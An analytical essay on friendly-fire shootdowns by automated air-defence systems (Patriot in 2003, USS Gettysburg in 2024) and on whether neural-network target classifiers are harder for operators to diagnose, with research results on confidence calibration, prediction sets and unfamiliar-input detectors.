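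Hawley wants crews to have expertise, which he defines as the ability to think critically about a situation they have never seen. They need to know how the classification software works and when it tends to go wrong to do this. He recommends repeated practice on hard cases with expert instructors, and the Defense Science Board similarly called for confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". Research suggests that operators need several years of full-time work just to reach what Hawley calls journeyman level, but the Army usually moved them to other jobs before then.

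Hawley's team demonstrated this kind of training with a working Patriot unit and reported good results. He later complained in Armed Forces Journal that units could get extra training equipment but the Army had not restructured the training itself. The Army did begin to teach operators how to question the system's classifications. It also added a setting called Weapon Safe, which prevents Patriot from engaging a track until an operator explicitly agrees. Yet in 2017 Hawley wrote that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script.

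By then he had become more pessimistic about training as well. He warned that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, but added that he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for this job. He considered it unreasonable in many respects to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. If so, better training might reduce these accidents but would not prevent them.

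Requiring consent has limits too. It would probably have saved the F/A-18, because the tactical director never meant to fire. It would have been much less likely to save the Tornado because, according to the Ministry of Defence, the crew that fired on it had a minute to decide and chose to launch. That crew needed better information about the track, which a request to confirm the shot would not have provided.

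### USS Gettysburg loses its means of identification

The Gettysburg's crew had more ways to identify an aircraft than the Patriot crew in Kuwait. The ship could query a jet's IFF, and it received Link 16, a data network that connects ships and aircraft. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* explains that aircraft on this network automatically send their position and identity in PPLI messages. The ship had been having trouble with both IFF and Link 16 when it fired on the two jets in the early hours of 22 December 2024, local time.

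The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes sailors who told the Navy's investigators that the IFF had failed intermittently and in several ways. Sometimes the display showed stale data, sometimes one type of reply did not appear at all, and sometimes the IFF data did not match the shared radar picture that ships build by pooling their measurements. Link 16 had been getting worse for weeks. On the evening of the shootdown it went down for about three hours, according to Marine Corps Times, and came back more than two hours before the ship fired. The investigators nevertheless listed a problem with the PPLI messages among the ship's deficiencies.

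An intermittent fault like this can mislead operators more than a complete breakdown. If no aircraft ever replied, they would soon suspect their own equipment, but when some replies get through, a missing one looks like evidence about the aircraft.

The Washington Times (2025) reports that the watch in the ship's combat information center changed while the jets were returning to the carrier that night, and that the new operators did not know the IFF wasn't working. Earlier failures had also not been properly reported up the chain of command. The investigators wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were both working.

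Several other things made the jets look hostile. The Gettysburg's crew thought all the friendly aircraft had already landed. The crew had reduced the main radar's coverage for a helicopter landing and restored it shortly before the shots. A radar aircraft overhead was also having trouble with its radar. The Houthis had responded to that day's American strikes sooner than expected, with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles. The jets first appeared on the ship's screens as unknown contacts, and the crew came to believe they were more cruise missiles.

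A Navy officer later told reporters that the IFF problem was "not just a cruiser issue" and affected the fleet "across the board". Another officer said that the Navy had spent over $55 million since the shootdown on correcting faults in Aegis, the combat system that manages such ships' sensors and weapons. Operators could not have been expected to trace a software fault that the Navy itself did not yet understand. But the crew only needed to know that their IFF was unreliable that night, in which case a missing reply would have meant very little.

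### Whether the captain should have known

The investigators concluded that the decision to fire was "wrong when measured against the totality of information available" to the Gettysburg's commanding officer. They also called it "neither reasonable nor prudent", as quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. They found that sailors across the carrier group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown but did not provide "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague is about to make a mistake.

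The crew should have known from "multiple data points" that the jets were friendly, and the group's legal officer noticed friendly markings. The ship had been having IFF trouble for weeks, and some of its sailors knew about it. After the first reports of an engagement, the group's battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The investigators also thought the admiral in charge of the group should have stopped the ship from firing on the second jet.

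However, the "totality of information available" included more than the captain knew. The same investigators wrote that he had "low situational awareness", that his team could not help him regain it, and that earlier decisions, some of them beyond his control, had constrained him. They could gather the information from every screen and put it in order afterwards, whereas he had to rely on what people told him while he thought missiles were approaching. The legal officer's observation may have come too late to stop the first shot. Hawley saw much the same problem in the Army's reprimand of the tactical director.

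The finding looks sound for the carrier group as a whole but less convincing as a judgement on one man. The equipment failures explain why the jets did not show up as friendly, but not why sailors who knew about the IFF trouble didn't tell the next watch, which would have been easy. The Gettysburg had also spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the carrier group, so the people who needed to warn one another had had little practice working together.

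The Navy's own short account, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the misidentification to too little integrated training and a lack of forceful backup and cohesion. It doesn't mention the equipment, including the faulty IFF, although the Navy thought the wider software problems were worth spending $55 million on. The fuller investigation is more balanced, but the Navy redacted many of its conclusions before publishing it.

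### The failures that operators caught

Two of Patriot's eleven engagements in 2003, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. Hawley rightly called this unacceptable, but the figure doesn't measure how often crews failed to catch wrong labels. Calculating that also requires the number of times Patriot mislabelled a friendly aircraft and the crew refused to fire. If that happened 38 times, the crews caught 38 of 40 errors, or 95%. If it never happened, they caught none. The same two inquiries would have followed in either case.

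There is little evidence about the errors that crews caught. A decision not to fire leaves no wreckage to investigate, and the operators may never learn that they were right. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports from the 1991 Gulf War of "close calls" in which Patriot misidentified tracks in automatic mode. Task & Purpose reports that the Gettysburg tracked a third friendly aircraft and didn't fire on it, but it is unclear whether someone recognised the jet or the engagement ended before the ship would have fired.

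Inquiries are much better at establishing how an accident happened than how much each factor contributed. The RAF board had the Tornado's data recorder, its wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses, and it could trace the sequence from a transponder fault to a missile launch. But it listed eight contributory factors without estimating how much each one mattered, so it is hard to tell whether narrower criteria would have prevented more accidents than better communications. Hawley says that specialists in his own field, human factors, can predict very well what kinds of errors operators of a system like Patriot will make, but are very weak at predicting when or how often those errors will happen.

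## Arguments over whether learned perception makes diagnosis harder

The Patriot crews of 2003 had to judge labels that software assigned using criteria people had written. Writers on military AI disagree about whether the crews' job would have been harder if a neural network had produced the labels, and they argue largely from accidents that did not involve neural networks. One way to compare the two kinds of software is to work out what a crew could learn about the same mistake with each.

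### The same false label from a rule and from a network

Suppose a friendly jet with a broken transponder is returning to its carrier, and the software on a nearby cruiser labels it "missile". The label might come from a written rule that counts an object as a missile if it is flying faster than 250 metres per second, descending, heading within five degrees of the ship and not answering IFF. The jet is flying at 270 metres per second and meets all four conditions. Or the label might come from a neural network that classifies the picture from an infrared camera, in which case the screen shows "missile, 91%".

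Ten seconds later, the jet is 2.7 kilometres closer. An operator who knows the rule can reason that a friendly jet without a working transponder would also meet all four conditions. That doesn't prove the object is a jet, but it gives the operator a reason to ask others in the room whether any friendly aircraft is returning without IFF. An operator using the network has no conditions to check, only a picture, which might settle the matter at once or might be too unclear to help.

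After ten minutes the engagement is over, but the crew still has to decide how far to trust the next label. With the rule, they can compare the recorded track with the four conditions and conclude that every returning jet without IFF will get the same label. They may also be able to do something about it. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) describes how a board of officers and senior enlisted crew on Aegis ships prepares packages of settings for the system's automated behaviour before each deployment. The captain can then activate whichever fits the situation. With the network, the crew can replay the video and might notice that the label changed from "aircraft" to "missile" when the jet turned towards the ship. But they can't tell whether the cause was the head-on view, glare off the sea or a patch of haze, each of which would be a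 different reason to distrust the next label.

Ten days later, engineers working on the problem can run the written rule over old recordings, count how many friendly aircraft it would have mislabelled, and narrow it. They can also investigate the network by editing the haze out of the picture or substituting another angle until the label changes, then retrain it on more pictures of approaching jets. But retraining also adjusts weights that affect other labels, so they have to test the whole classifier again. Testing gives weaker assurance than proof, but UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, considered it impossible at the time to prove formally how such systems behave.

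This investigation is possible only if the ship saved the picture. Feldman and colleagues expect people to be able to analyse most engagements by intelligent weapons only in hindsight, so they want these weapons to record their inputs in a form that investigators can trace to each action or recommendation.

### The case that networks make diagnosis harder

At Three Mile Island a valve had stuck, and on the Tornado a power supply had probably failed. But when a network mislabels a jet, every component may be working as designed, so no alarm goes off. Feldman and colleagues think the unobserved parts of a network's processing are prone to what Perrow called normal accidents, and *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’* (Maas, 2018) applies the term to AI in general. UNIDIR adds that machine-learning systems tend to be tightly coupled, because many rely on a single large network that is mostly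 opaque after training.

The cruiser example weakens this argument, because the written rule also worked as intended and raised no alarm. UNIDIR also seems to stretch the term "coupling", since a weapon's slack depends on whether it waits for approval, not on how its classifier works.

A better argument is that a network's internal states have no names an operator could use. Crews already talk about the speed, heading and IFF replies that a rule uses, but they can't discuss whether one of a network's thousands of intermediate numbers looks too high. UNIDIR observes that even the people who run such a system don't fully understand the logic it has learned. It also doubts the common assumption that designers can always keep a system safe by inspecting and changing its code.

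This difference matters much more after ten minutes, when the crew is deciding what to distrust next, than after ten seconds. But names for failures only help people who have learned them, and Patriot crews never received the warning that the system could misclassify aircraft as missiles.

Scharre worries most about mistakes that do not resemble human ones. He cites a 2015 study by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, in which networks identified animals and other objects, with over 99.6% confidence, in patterns that look to people like static or wavy lines. Scharre accepts that any classifier will make some mistakes, but he is concerned that when mistakes are "completely alien to humans", it is hard for a person to predict when the next one will come.

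People also confuse jets with missiles, as the crew of the Gettysburg did, so an approaching jet is a poor example of this. An experienced operator would expect that mistake and watch for it. Experience would help much less if the network identified jets correctly in most weather and failed only against a certain texture of cloud. The 2015 study shows that networks can make very strange mistakes, but the researchers generated those images to fool them, so it doesn't establish how often a ship's camera would record anything similar. Scharre also avoids calling complex autonomous systems unpredictable. He thinks they may behave predictably and safely in most conditions, while their operators remain unsure where those conditions end.

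Another problem is that a flaw in one weapon's software is probably present in every weapon of that type. Scharre contrasts this with people, who often reach different conclusions in the same situation, so he considers it extremely unlikely that thousands of them would make precisely the same mistake. Feldman and colleagues similarly argue that there is often only one "best" network model for a given set of data, and that if everyone uses it, they all share its weaknesses. They recommend building several different models for the same job.

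Suppose two classifiers each mislabel one friendly jet in 100. If their errors are independent, both will mislabel the same jet once in 10,000 times, so the second classifier is a very valuable check on the first. If the second repeats half of the first one's errors, both will be wrong once in 200 times. If they are identical copies given the same image, both will be wrong once in 100 times, and the second is worthless as a check.

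Written rules have the same problem, and in the cruiser example theirs is worse than the network's. A second ship would measure roughly the same speed and descent and would also receive no transponder signal, so its copy of the rule would very probably give the same answer. But its camera would view the jet from another angle, so its copy of the network might get the label right. Separately built models could help with either kind of software, though UNIDIR warns that backups can also cause accidents, because they add interactions and make it harder for operators to see what is happening.

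UNIDIR also explains why operators may not diagnose a surprise in time. The risk is greatest when a machine acts without an immediate instruction and gives little feedback about what it is doing, and the operator does not fully understand how it behaves in different situations. These conditions could apply to a weapon with a neural network, but UNIDIR's example is the programmable autopilot.

### The case that all software is opaque in ten seconds

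*Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) distinguishes between systems that are too complicated for people to follow in practice and neural networks that may be opaque even in principle. An operator with ten seconds to respond to a possible missile has no time to read source code, so the distinction makes little difference to them.

Scharre largely concedes this. He writes that complex rule-based systems can also be opaque to trained users and even to their designers. On the F-22 fighter's first deployment to the Pacific, the computers on eight aircraft shut down as they crossed the international date line, a problem that testing had missed. In 2009, the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447 froze and the autopilot disengaged. The pilots correctly identified the loss of airspeed readings within eleven seconds, while the aircraft was still flying normally, but they then misunderstood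 what it was doing and stalled it. All 228 people on board died. Scharre partly blames poor interfaces and opaque automation.

These examples show that conventional software can baffle experts, but not that it is always as baffling as a neural network. The operator on the cruiser needs only a short, accurate account of what the code does, which the rule's four conditions provide, and not the source code itself. No equally short account of the network would be accurate. In practice the difference between the software and the network is smaller, because real classification software is more complicated than four conditions and crews may never learn how it works.

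### Checking the label against the picture

Operators have one advantage with a network that labels images: they can look at the image themselves, whereas a radar track contains nothing they could recognise. Scharre describes a hypothetical drone that hunts for enemy radars and sends a picture of each target to a human controller, who approves or refuses the strike. He thinks this would need relatively little bandwidth.

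This advantage comes from the camera, though, not the network. If the cruiser with the written rule carried the same camera, its operator could check the label in the same way. The operator of a network trained on raw radar signals would have no picture to check the label against. Comparing a rule that uses radar with a network that uses pictures therefore mixes up how the software classifies objects with what the operator can see.

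The operator also needs a clear enough picture to check by eye. A fighter about 12 metres across, seen head-on from 10 kilometres away, would be about 4 pixels wide on a camera that spreads 640 pixels over a 10-degree view. Zooming in to 2 degrees would make it about 22 pixels wide, perhaps enough to make out wings. At 270 metres per second, the jet would cover those 10 kilometres in 37 seconds, so the operator would have less time left as the picture became clearer. Checking by eye is much more promising for a parked truck under a slow drone than for an object flying towards a ship.

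Even a clear picture helps only if the operator looks at it critically, and automation bias makes this less likely. According to an occasional paper from the Australian Army Research Centre on software that detects and labels objects on a screen, people assume the labels will reduce errors, but there is "little empirical evidence" for this.

Operators can diagnose failures more easily when the network has a narrow job and other people or sensors can contradict it. UNIDIR noted that most civilian uses of machine learning at the time supplemented human experts instead of replacing them. An analyst who spends an hour on a picture flagged by a network can consult maps, earlier pictures and colleagues. Wood goes further and argues that opacity is sometimes harmless, as with the AI pilots that DARPA developed for close-range dogfights, where he thinks targeting mistakes are far less likely.

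That may be true of a dogfight in which everyone knows which aircraft is the enemy, but Wood offers no figures. The F/A-18s lost over Iraq and the Red Sea show that identifying a jet can be the hard part. Narrow jobs may also expand. Feldman and colleagues predict that successful systems will gradually push people into a supervisory role and then leave them as "killswitch" operators for weapons that are always on. If so, operators would lose the time they had to second-guess the system.

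### Wood's case for training over explanation

Wood thinks explanations mainly help engineers, who use them to build systems and investigate failures. If a weapon acts without supervision, nobody can read its explanations during the mission. Reading them beforehand doesn't solve this, because nobody knows which objects the weapon will encounter, from what angle or in what light. A list of explanations covering every possibility would be too long to use, and a shorter one might leave out the ones that matter.

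Wood sees a similar dilemma with supervised weapons, even though someone is there to read the explanation. A short explanation may omit the factor that caused the mistake, while a complete one would take too long to read in combat and might require training in computer science. Explanations can also mislead. In an example he borrows from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, a heat map of the evidence that a picture contains a Siberian husky looks almost the same as a heat map of the evidence that it contains a flute. Wood also fears that commanders will treat explanations as a formality and then give the weapon to people who barely know it.

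Wood would prefer each system to have a dedicated handler, as a military dog does. A handler knows from long experience when the dog is likely to misbehave, even without being able to read its mind. An animal psychologist may understand dogs better in general and still be worse at predicting that particular dog. Wood can tell apart six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, Buddy, and only some of them mean that Buddy needs to go on the lead. He could describe them to a stranger, but "faster and more frantic" means little to someone who doesn't know how Buddy normally sniffs.

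The analogy is fair in that people can learn to anticipate failures without knowing what causes them. On the cruiser, a handler who had watched the network for two years might know that it does badly with head-on jets in haze. That knowledge would be useful within ten seconds, while a written explanation might not be.

But the handler must have seen enough failures to learn from, and a good classifier may rarely fail. Extensive testing, which Wood recommends, could produce more failures, but testers can only include conditions they have thought of. The Army moved Patriot operators to other jobs before they became expert, so long partnerships would also require a different personnel system. And unlike a dog, a network can change its behavior overnight when its software is updated.

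Two of Wood's other assumptions weaken his argument. He assumes that militaries acting in good faith will set their weapons to avoid false targets, even if they miss more real ones. This suits a drone looking for tanks near a village, but missing a real missile could sink the cruiser, so its designers have good reason to choose the opposite setting. His dilemma about short and long explanations also depends on networks being hard to summarise. It doesn't apply to the written rule, whose explanation is both short and complete. Wood therefore gives good reasons to doubt that explanations will help operators diagnose failures, but those reasons also support the claim that learned perception is harder to diagnose.

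### Ding's argument about how militaries develop software

In *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that complexity gets too much of the blame for military accidents. He looks instead at how armed forces buy software. They have typically used a "waterfall" process, in which officials specify what they want, a contractor builds it, and the operators try it out near the end, when it is too late to change the basic design. Ding thinks this produces confusing displays, leaves some dangers undiscovered, and makes the known ones too expensive to fix.

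His clearest example against Perrow is the Patriot battery that failed to intercept a Scud missile in the 1991 Gulf War. The Scud hit a US barracks at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A timing error in the software had grown while the computer ran for a long time without a restart, so the battery tracked missiles less precisely. Specialists already understood the error and had written a correction, but they hadn't made it a priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long. The failure was within human understanding, but the people who understood the software didn't know how soldiers used it.

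Ding also examines the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The altitude readings on the ship's Aegis system correctly increased as the airliner climbed, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking jet might. Aegis did not display whether altitude was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings taken at different times. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on ships in Vietnam, had argued unsuccessfully in the 1970s for an indicator showing the direction of altitude change. He told Ding that the Navy discussed the specification with RCA in a single meeting of a few hours.

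An indicator might well have helped, but Jaffe acknowledged that his managers had some valid objections. The display had little space, more information could overload the crew, and the shape of the radar beam could make the calculation unreliable. Consulting sailors earlier might have resolved these problems or confirmed them.

Another reconstruction of the accident suggests that Aegis automatically gave the airliner a new track number, and that the old number then belonged to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. When the crew asked about the old number, they would have received correct information about the Navy aircraft, not the airliner. Ding says the designers should at least have included an alert for such changes. This account also undermines Wood's claim that poor teamwork between people, machines and units caused the shootdown, rather than the crew's lack of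 understanding of Aegis. If the software swapped the numbers without telling anyone, the crew didn't understand something important about Aegis, for reasons unrelated to neural networks.

Ding chose accidents that other scholars had used to illustrate rival theories, which makes his test harder to pass. His evidence that the alternative to waterfall development works is weaker. During the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, the Air Force's software unit, Kessel Run, fixed its flight-planning tool within twelve hours, using feedback from the people using it. But as Ding acknowledges, this was one 17-day mission, and errors in planning software have different consequences from errors in a weapon. Showing that waterfall development causes more accidents would require comparing many systems, including some that never had an accident.

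None of Ding's four cases involves learned perception. He accepts that military AI differs from older software in many ways, but argues that the lessons still apply because it is also software. In the example of the imaginary cruiser, developers who talked with crews early might have learned that jets sometimes return with broken transponders. They could then have narrowed the rule or given the network more pictures of approaching jets. They could also have put reports of faulty transponders next to the label, which would help operators diagnose the mistake with either kind of software. *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems* (2025) takes a similar view and recommends building human agency into these systems from before development through the review after use.

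Ding's argument explains why crews end up with systems they can't diagnose, so it is largely compatible with the claim that networks are harder to diagnose. He says the way militaries develop software can lead them to field complex and tightly coupled systems. But his remedy conflicts with Wood's, because Ding wants developers to revise software often in response to its users, while Wood wants handlers to know one system intimately. Frequent retraining could remove a network's known mistakes and introduce others that its handler has never seen.

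### Which premises are empirical

Some premises in these arguments don't need experimental support. Unlike a written rule, a trained network doesn't come with a list of conditions that people can name. Identical copies of a classifier will also normally give the same label to the same input.

Researchers could test whether a network's mistakes are too strange for operators to anticipate by letting operators watch a classifier for several weeks and then asking them to predict which new pictures it will get wrong. If they did no better than newcomers, that would seriously weaken Wood's case for handlers. If they predicted its failures as well as they predicted those of a written rule, there would be much less reason for Scharre's worry about alien mistakes. Researchers could also measure how often copies that view an object from different angles, or separately built models, make the same errors.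 Without that measurement, nobody can say how much a second opinion helps.

The claim that all software is equally opaque to an operator with only ten seconds needs testing with people. An experiment could show trained crews the same picture and the same false "missile" label, produced in turn by a rule they had studied, a rule they had never seen, and a neural network. If studying the rule made no difference, a network's lack of a readable rule would hinder operators little in those ten seconds, although it could still hinder them a great deal ten minutes later.

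## Laboratory tests of whether a network's own signals reveal its errors

Researchers can test whether a network's signals reveal its errors before testing whether displaying those signals helps operators. They give the network pictures whose contents they know, then check whether its confidence scores, alarms or saliency maps differ when it mislabels a picture.

### What a score of 99% measures

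The standard formula for turning a classifier's raw scores into percentages is called softmax:

share of a label = e^(its score) ÷ (the sum of e^(score) over all labels)

Suppose a network gives a picture scores of 6 for missile, 1 for aircraft and 0 for drone. Since e^6 is about 403.4, e^1 is about 2.7 and e^0 is 1, the total is about 407.1. Missile gets 403.4 ÷ 407.1, or 99.1%, while aircraft gets 0.7% and drone 0.2%.

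The 99.1% means only that the score for missile was well ahead of the other two, so a weather balloon that produced the same scores would also get 99.1% for missile. Softmax also discards the overall level of the scores. If all three were 10 points lower, at −4, −9 and −10, missile would still get 99.1%.

Inkawhich, Davis and colleagues (2021) noted that the standard way of training radar target classifiers assumes that every object belongs to a known class and provides no way to handle objects that don't. Camera systems used to detect hostile drones have a similar problem. *An Uncertainty Quantification Framework for Counter Unmanned Aircraft Systems Using Deep Ensembles* describes their softmax scores as often overconfident, and birds easily trigger false detections.

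### Why confidence stops matching accuracy

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Researchers usually measure the mismatch by grouping answers with similar confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its accuracy. Suppose 800 answers average 95% confidence and 90% of them are right, while another 200 average 60% confidence and 50% are right. The gaps are 5 and 10 points, and their average weighted by group size, called the expected calibration error, is 6 points.

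A well-calibrated confidence score may still not help anyone find mistakes. A classifier that is right 90% of the time and assigns 90% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its score is the same for right and wrong answers.

Calibration also depends on how closely the pictures resemble those used in training. Engineers normally check it on pictures held back from the same collection as the training pictures. When the weather, the sensor or the viewing angle changes, accuracy may fall sharply while confidence stays high, as in a US Air Force test where confidence was 90% and accuracy about 25%. *Approaching Test Time Augmentation in the Context of Uncertainty Calibration* (2023) reports a similar problem after a milder change. Its networks were trained on one collection of aerial images, and their calibration was much worse on another collection showing the same types of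 scene.

The simplest remedy is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues popularised in 2017. Engineers divide every raw score by a constant, called the temperature, before applying softmax. At a temperature of 2, the scores 6, 1 and 0 become 3, 0.5 and 0, and the network's confidence in "missile" drops from 99% to 88%. At a temperature of 3, it is 76%. Engineers choose the temperature that makes confidence best match accuracy on the held-back pictures.

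Temperature scaling never changes the label, because dividing all the scores by the same number leaves the highest one highest. It also mostly preserves the ranking of pictures by confidence, so a mislabelled jet that ranked above a real missile will usually still do so. The method therefore makes the confidence percentage more accurate on average but does little to separate right labels from wrong ones.

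Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested how well corrections to a network's confidence work when conditions change. They trained 420 networks across eight tasks, including reading mammograms and chest X-rays, and tested them on pictures from other scanners, places or populations. Methods designed for changed conditions were not reliably better than simpler ones. For a single network, the most helpful step was adding irrelevant pictures of textures, about one for every ten ordinary pictures, when tuning the correction. With this addition, plain temperature scaling did at least as well as a specialised method.

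The textures probably work by raising the temperature, which lowers confidence on everything. That would fit another finding, that better calibration under new conditions often came with worse calibration under familiar ones. A ship's crew might get more realistic scores in strange weather but scores that are too low on an ordinary day, and they would need to know which kind of day it was to interpret the scores.

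### Several networks, or several labels

An ensemble averages the outputs of several networks trained separately for the same task. Roschewitz and colleagues found that ensembles of three were better calibrated under changed conditions than single networks, whichever correction they used. Networks first trained on huge general image collections gave the best results. The texture pictures that helped single networks often made ensembles worse.

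Disagreement within an ensemble can also provide a crude diagnosis that a single percentage can't. Suppose two networks each give 50% to missile and 50% to aircraft. Their average is 50–50. The average is also 50–50 if one network gives 100% to missile and the other gives 100% to aircraft. A standard measure of disagreement takes the uncertainty of the average and subtracts the average uncertainty of the individual outputs. It is 0 bits for the first pair and 1 bit for the second. In the first case, the picture itself may be ambiguous, and a closer view might settle it. In the second, the training probably didn't determine how to label such a picture, and a closer view may not help.

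Conformal prediction gives the operator a set of possible labels instead of one. Engineers take pictures that the network has not trained on and find a cut-off that the network's percentage for the true label exceeds in, say, 90% of them. If the cut-off is 8%, a picture that the network rates 82% missile, 11% aircraft and 7% drone gets the set "missile or aircraft". The operator then knows which alternative to rule out. Raising the 90% target makes the sets larger, and *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) points out that at 100% the set has to contain every label, which makes it useless.

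The method guarantees that about 90% of the sets will contain the true label, however bad the network is. But *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) gives one condition for this guarantee, exchangeability. Roughly, this means that shuffling the new pictures together with the calibration pictures would make no statistical difference. A ship that enters a kind of haze missing from the calibration pictures breaks this condition.

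Even when the condition holds, the guarantee applies only on average. The sets could be right 90% of the time overall and still miss nearly every jet in haze, if such jets are rare. And if the network gives the balloon a 99% score for missile, the balloon's set will contain only "missile". *Calibrated confidences and prediction sets for open set SAR ATR*, by Chakravarthy, Ashby and Zelnio, used only a small amount of real radar data to adapt the approach to radar target recognition, including cases where the object belongs to no known class.

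### Alarms for unfamiliar pictures

An out-of-distribution detector scores how unfamiliar each picture is and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Researchers usually report its AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar picture scores higher than a random familiar one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect detector reaches 100%.

Early methods treated low softmax confidence as the sign of an unknown object. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) explains that deliberately misleading images can defeat this approach by getting high scores. It also works poorly on images that are not designed to mislead. In a comparison in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026), where viewing conditions changed in addition to the objects being unfamiliar, softmax confidence had an average AUROC of 63%. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, it also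 accepted 85% of unfamiliar ones.

Detectors that use the level of the raw scores, which softmax discards, did slightly better. One of them, called energy, adds up e^(score) over the labels and takes the logarithm of the sum. It gives 6.0 for the scores 6, 1 and 0 but −4.0 for the same scores lowered by 10 points, so it can distinguish two pictures that both get 99% from softmax. Its average AUROC was 68%. Eight detectors in the comparison did not use the training pictures, and the best of them reached 72%.

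Small changes in conditions are the hardest to detect. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) used photographs of familiar objects under changed conditions to test detectors that need no retraining. The detectors performed close to chance when the change was small, and most reached about 74% to 76% when it was larger.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that this approach is misconceived, because a classifier learns only what distinguishes its own classes from one another and may ignore features that would reveal an object from outside them. A network can distinguish missiles from aircraft by their outline without learning anything that separates missiles from balloons. A detector based on the network's uncertainty can therefore establish whether the network is uncertain between known labels,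 but not whether the picture shows something outside those classes.

Even an operator who knew for certain whether a picture was new to the network would not know whether its label was wrong, because some unfamiliar pictures are easy to classify and some familiar ones are hard.

### What happened with radar images

US Navy and Air Force researchers Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) examined this gap between unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*. They trained networks to recognise ten kinds of vehicle from simulated synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images with heavy random noise added. SAR builds a picture of the ground by combining echoes from along an aircraft's path. For each picture, the researchers' detector took the 256 numbers in the network's last hidden layer and measured how far they were from those of the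 nearest reference picture. It flagged the picture if that distance was greater than for 99% of the reference set.

The ranges below cover the four networks that they studied most closely.

| Test pictures | Flagged as unfamiliar | Labelled correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated, with noise as in training | 1–2% | 94–96% |
| Simulated, without the noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real, from similar angles | 16–32% | 69–87% |
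| Real, from a higher angle | 82–96% | 26–81% |

The simulated pictures without noise set off far more alarms than the real pictures from similar angles, yet the networks labelled more of the simulated pictures correctly. At the higher angle, the network with the most flagged pictures was also the most accurate, though that test had only 114 pictures. Rainey and colleagues conclude that their detector is not a good stand-in for accuracy.

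That seems right for comparisons between sets of pictures, but it slightly understates how well the detector works. Among the real pictures from similar angles, flagged ones were wrong more often than unflagged ones for all four networks. The most accurate network mislabelled 172 of 1,345 pictures. The detector flagged about 96 of those mistakes (56%) and about 336 of the 1,173 correct labels (29%). An operator would learn something from these flags, but would miss nearly half the errors and see more than three false alarms for every correct one.

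Radar is a difficult case, and *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (2024) attributes this to grainy noise in the images, background clutter and the similarity of echoes from different objects. But better training data can make a large difference. In *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025) trained networks to recognise ten radar targets and reject "confusers" (vehicles outside those ten). They included a few confusers in the training data and kept others back for the test.

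When trained on simulated images plus 250 real ones, a single network classified the ten targets with 86% accuracy. Averaging 25 networks raised accuracy to 92% and raised the AUROC for separating targets from confusers from 91% to 95%. With no real training images, averaging 25 networks lowered accuracy from 43% to 35% and the AUROC from 82% to 80%, although Flynn and colleagues describe ensembling as helping at every level of real data.

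Flynn and colleagues attribute the fall in accuracy to extra randomness from uninformed networks. Shared mistakes seem at least as likely a cause, because the network trained only on simulations was strongly biased towards a few classes. Averaging can't remove errors that the networks share, so twenty-five networks with the same flawed training data are a weak check on one another. Even the best ensemble made many more mistakes once it had to decide which objects to reject. Overall accuracy was then 74% with simple averaging and 76% with a more elaborate method of combining the networks.

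These figures may not carry over to infrared, where test images can be too similar to training images. *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI* (2024) describes a military infrared collection from 2006 with videos of nine vehicles and of people at distances of up to five kilometres. The backgrounds are similar, the cameras did not move, and successive frames are almost identical. If engineers put neighbouring frames in the training and test sets, the network is tested on near-copies of its training images. Good calibration on such a test would give a crew little reason to trust the network's confidence off an unfamiliar coast.

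### How many alarms would be real

Suppose a classifier produces 10,000 labels, of which 1% are wrong, and a monitor flags 90% of the wrong labels and 5% of the right ones. This monitor would be much better than the detectors above. It would flag 90 of the 100 wrong labels and 495 of the 9,900 right ones, so only about 15% of its 585 flags would mark real errors.

The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how often the classifier is wrong. With the same monitor, about 82% of alarms would be real if one label in five were wrong, but under 2% would be if one in a thousand were. If 1% of labels were wrong, the monitor would have to flag fewer than 1% of the correct labels for half its alarms to be real. Researchers often test monitors on sets where misclassified or unfamiliar pictures are common, so the alarms look more trustworthy there than they would on a ship.

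In *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR*, Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2024) simulated an enemy attaching small radar reflectors to vehicles to mislead classifiers. Three reflectors cut the accuracy of three classifiers from at least 97% to between 8% and 17%. The team then ran each image through a network many times with slightly different weights, and raised an alarm when the outputs disagreed by the measure described above for ensembles. When the alarm was set to flag 10% of normal images, it caught 66% to 86% of the altered ones. At 20%, it caught 81% to 92%.

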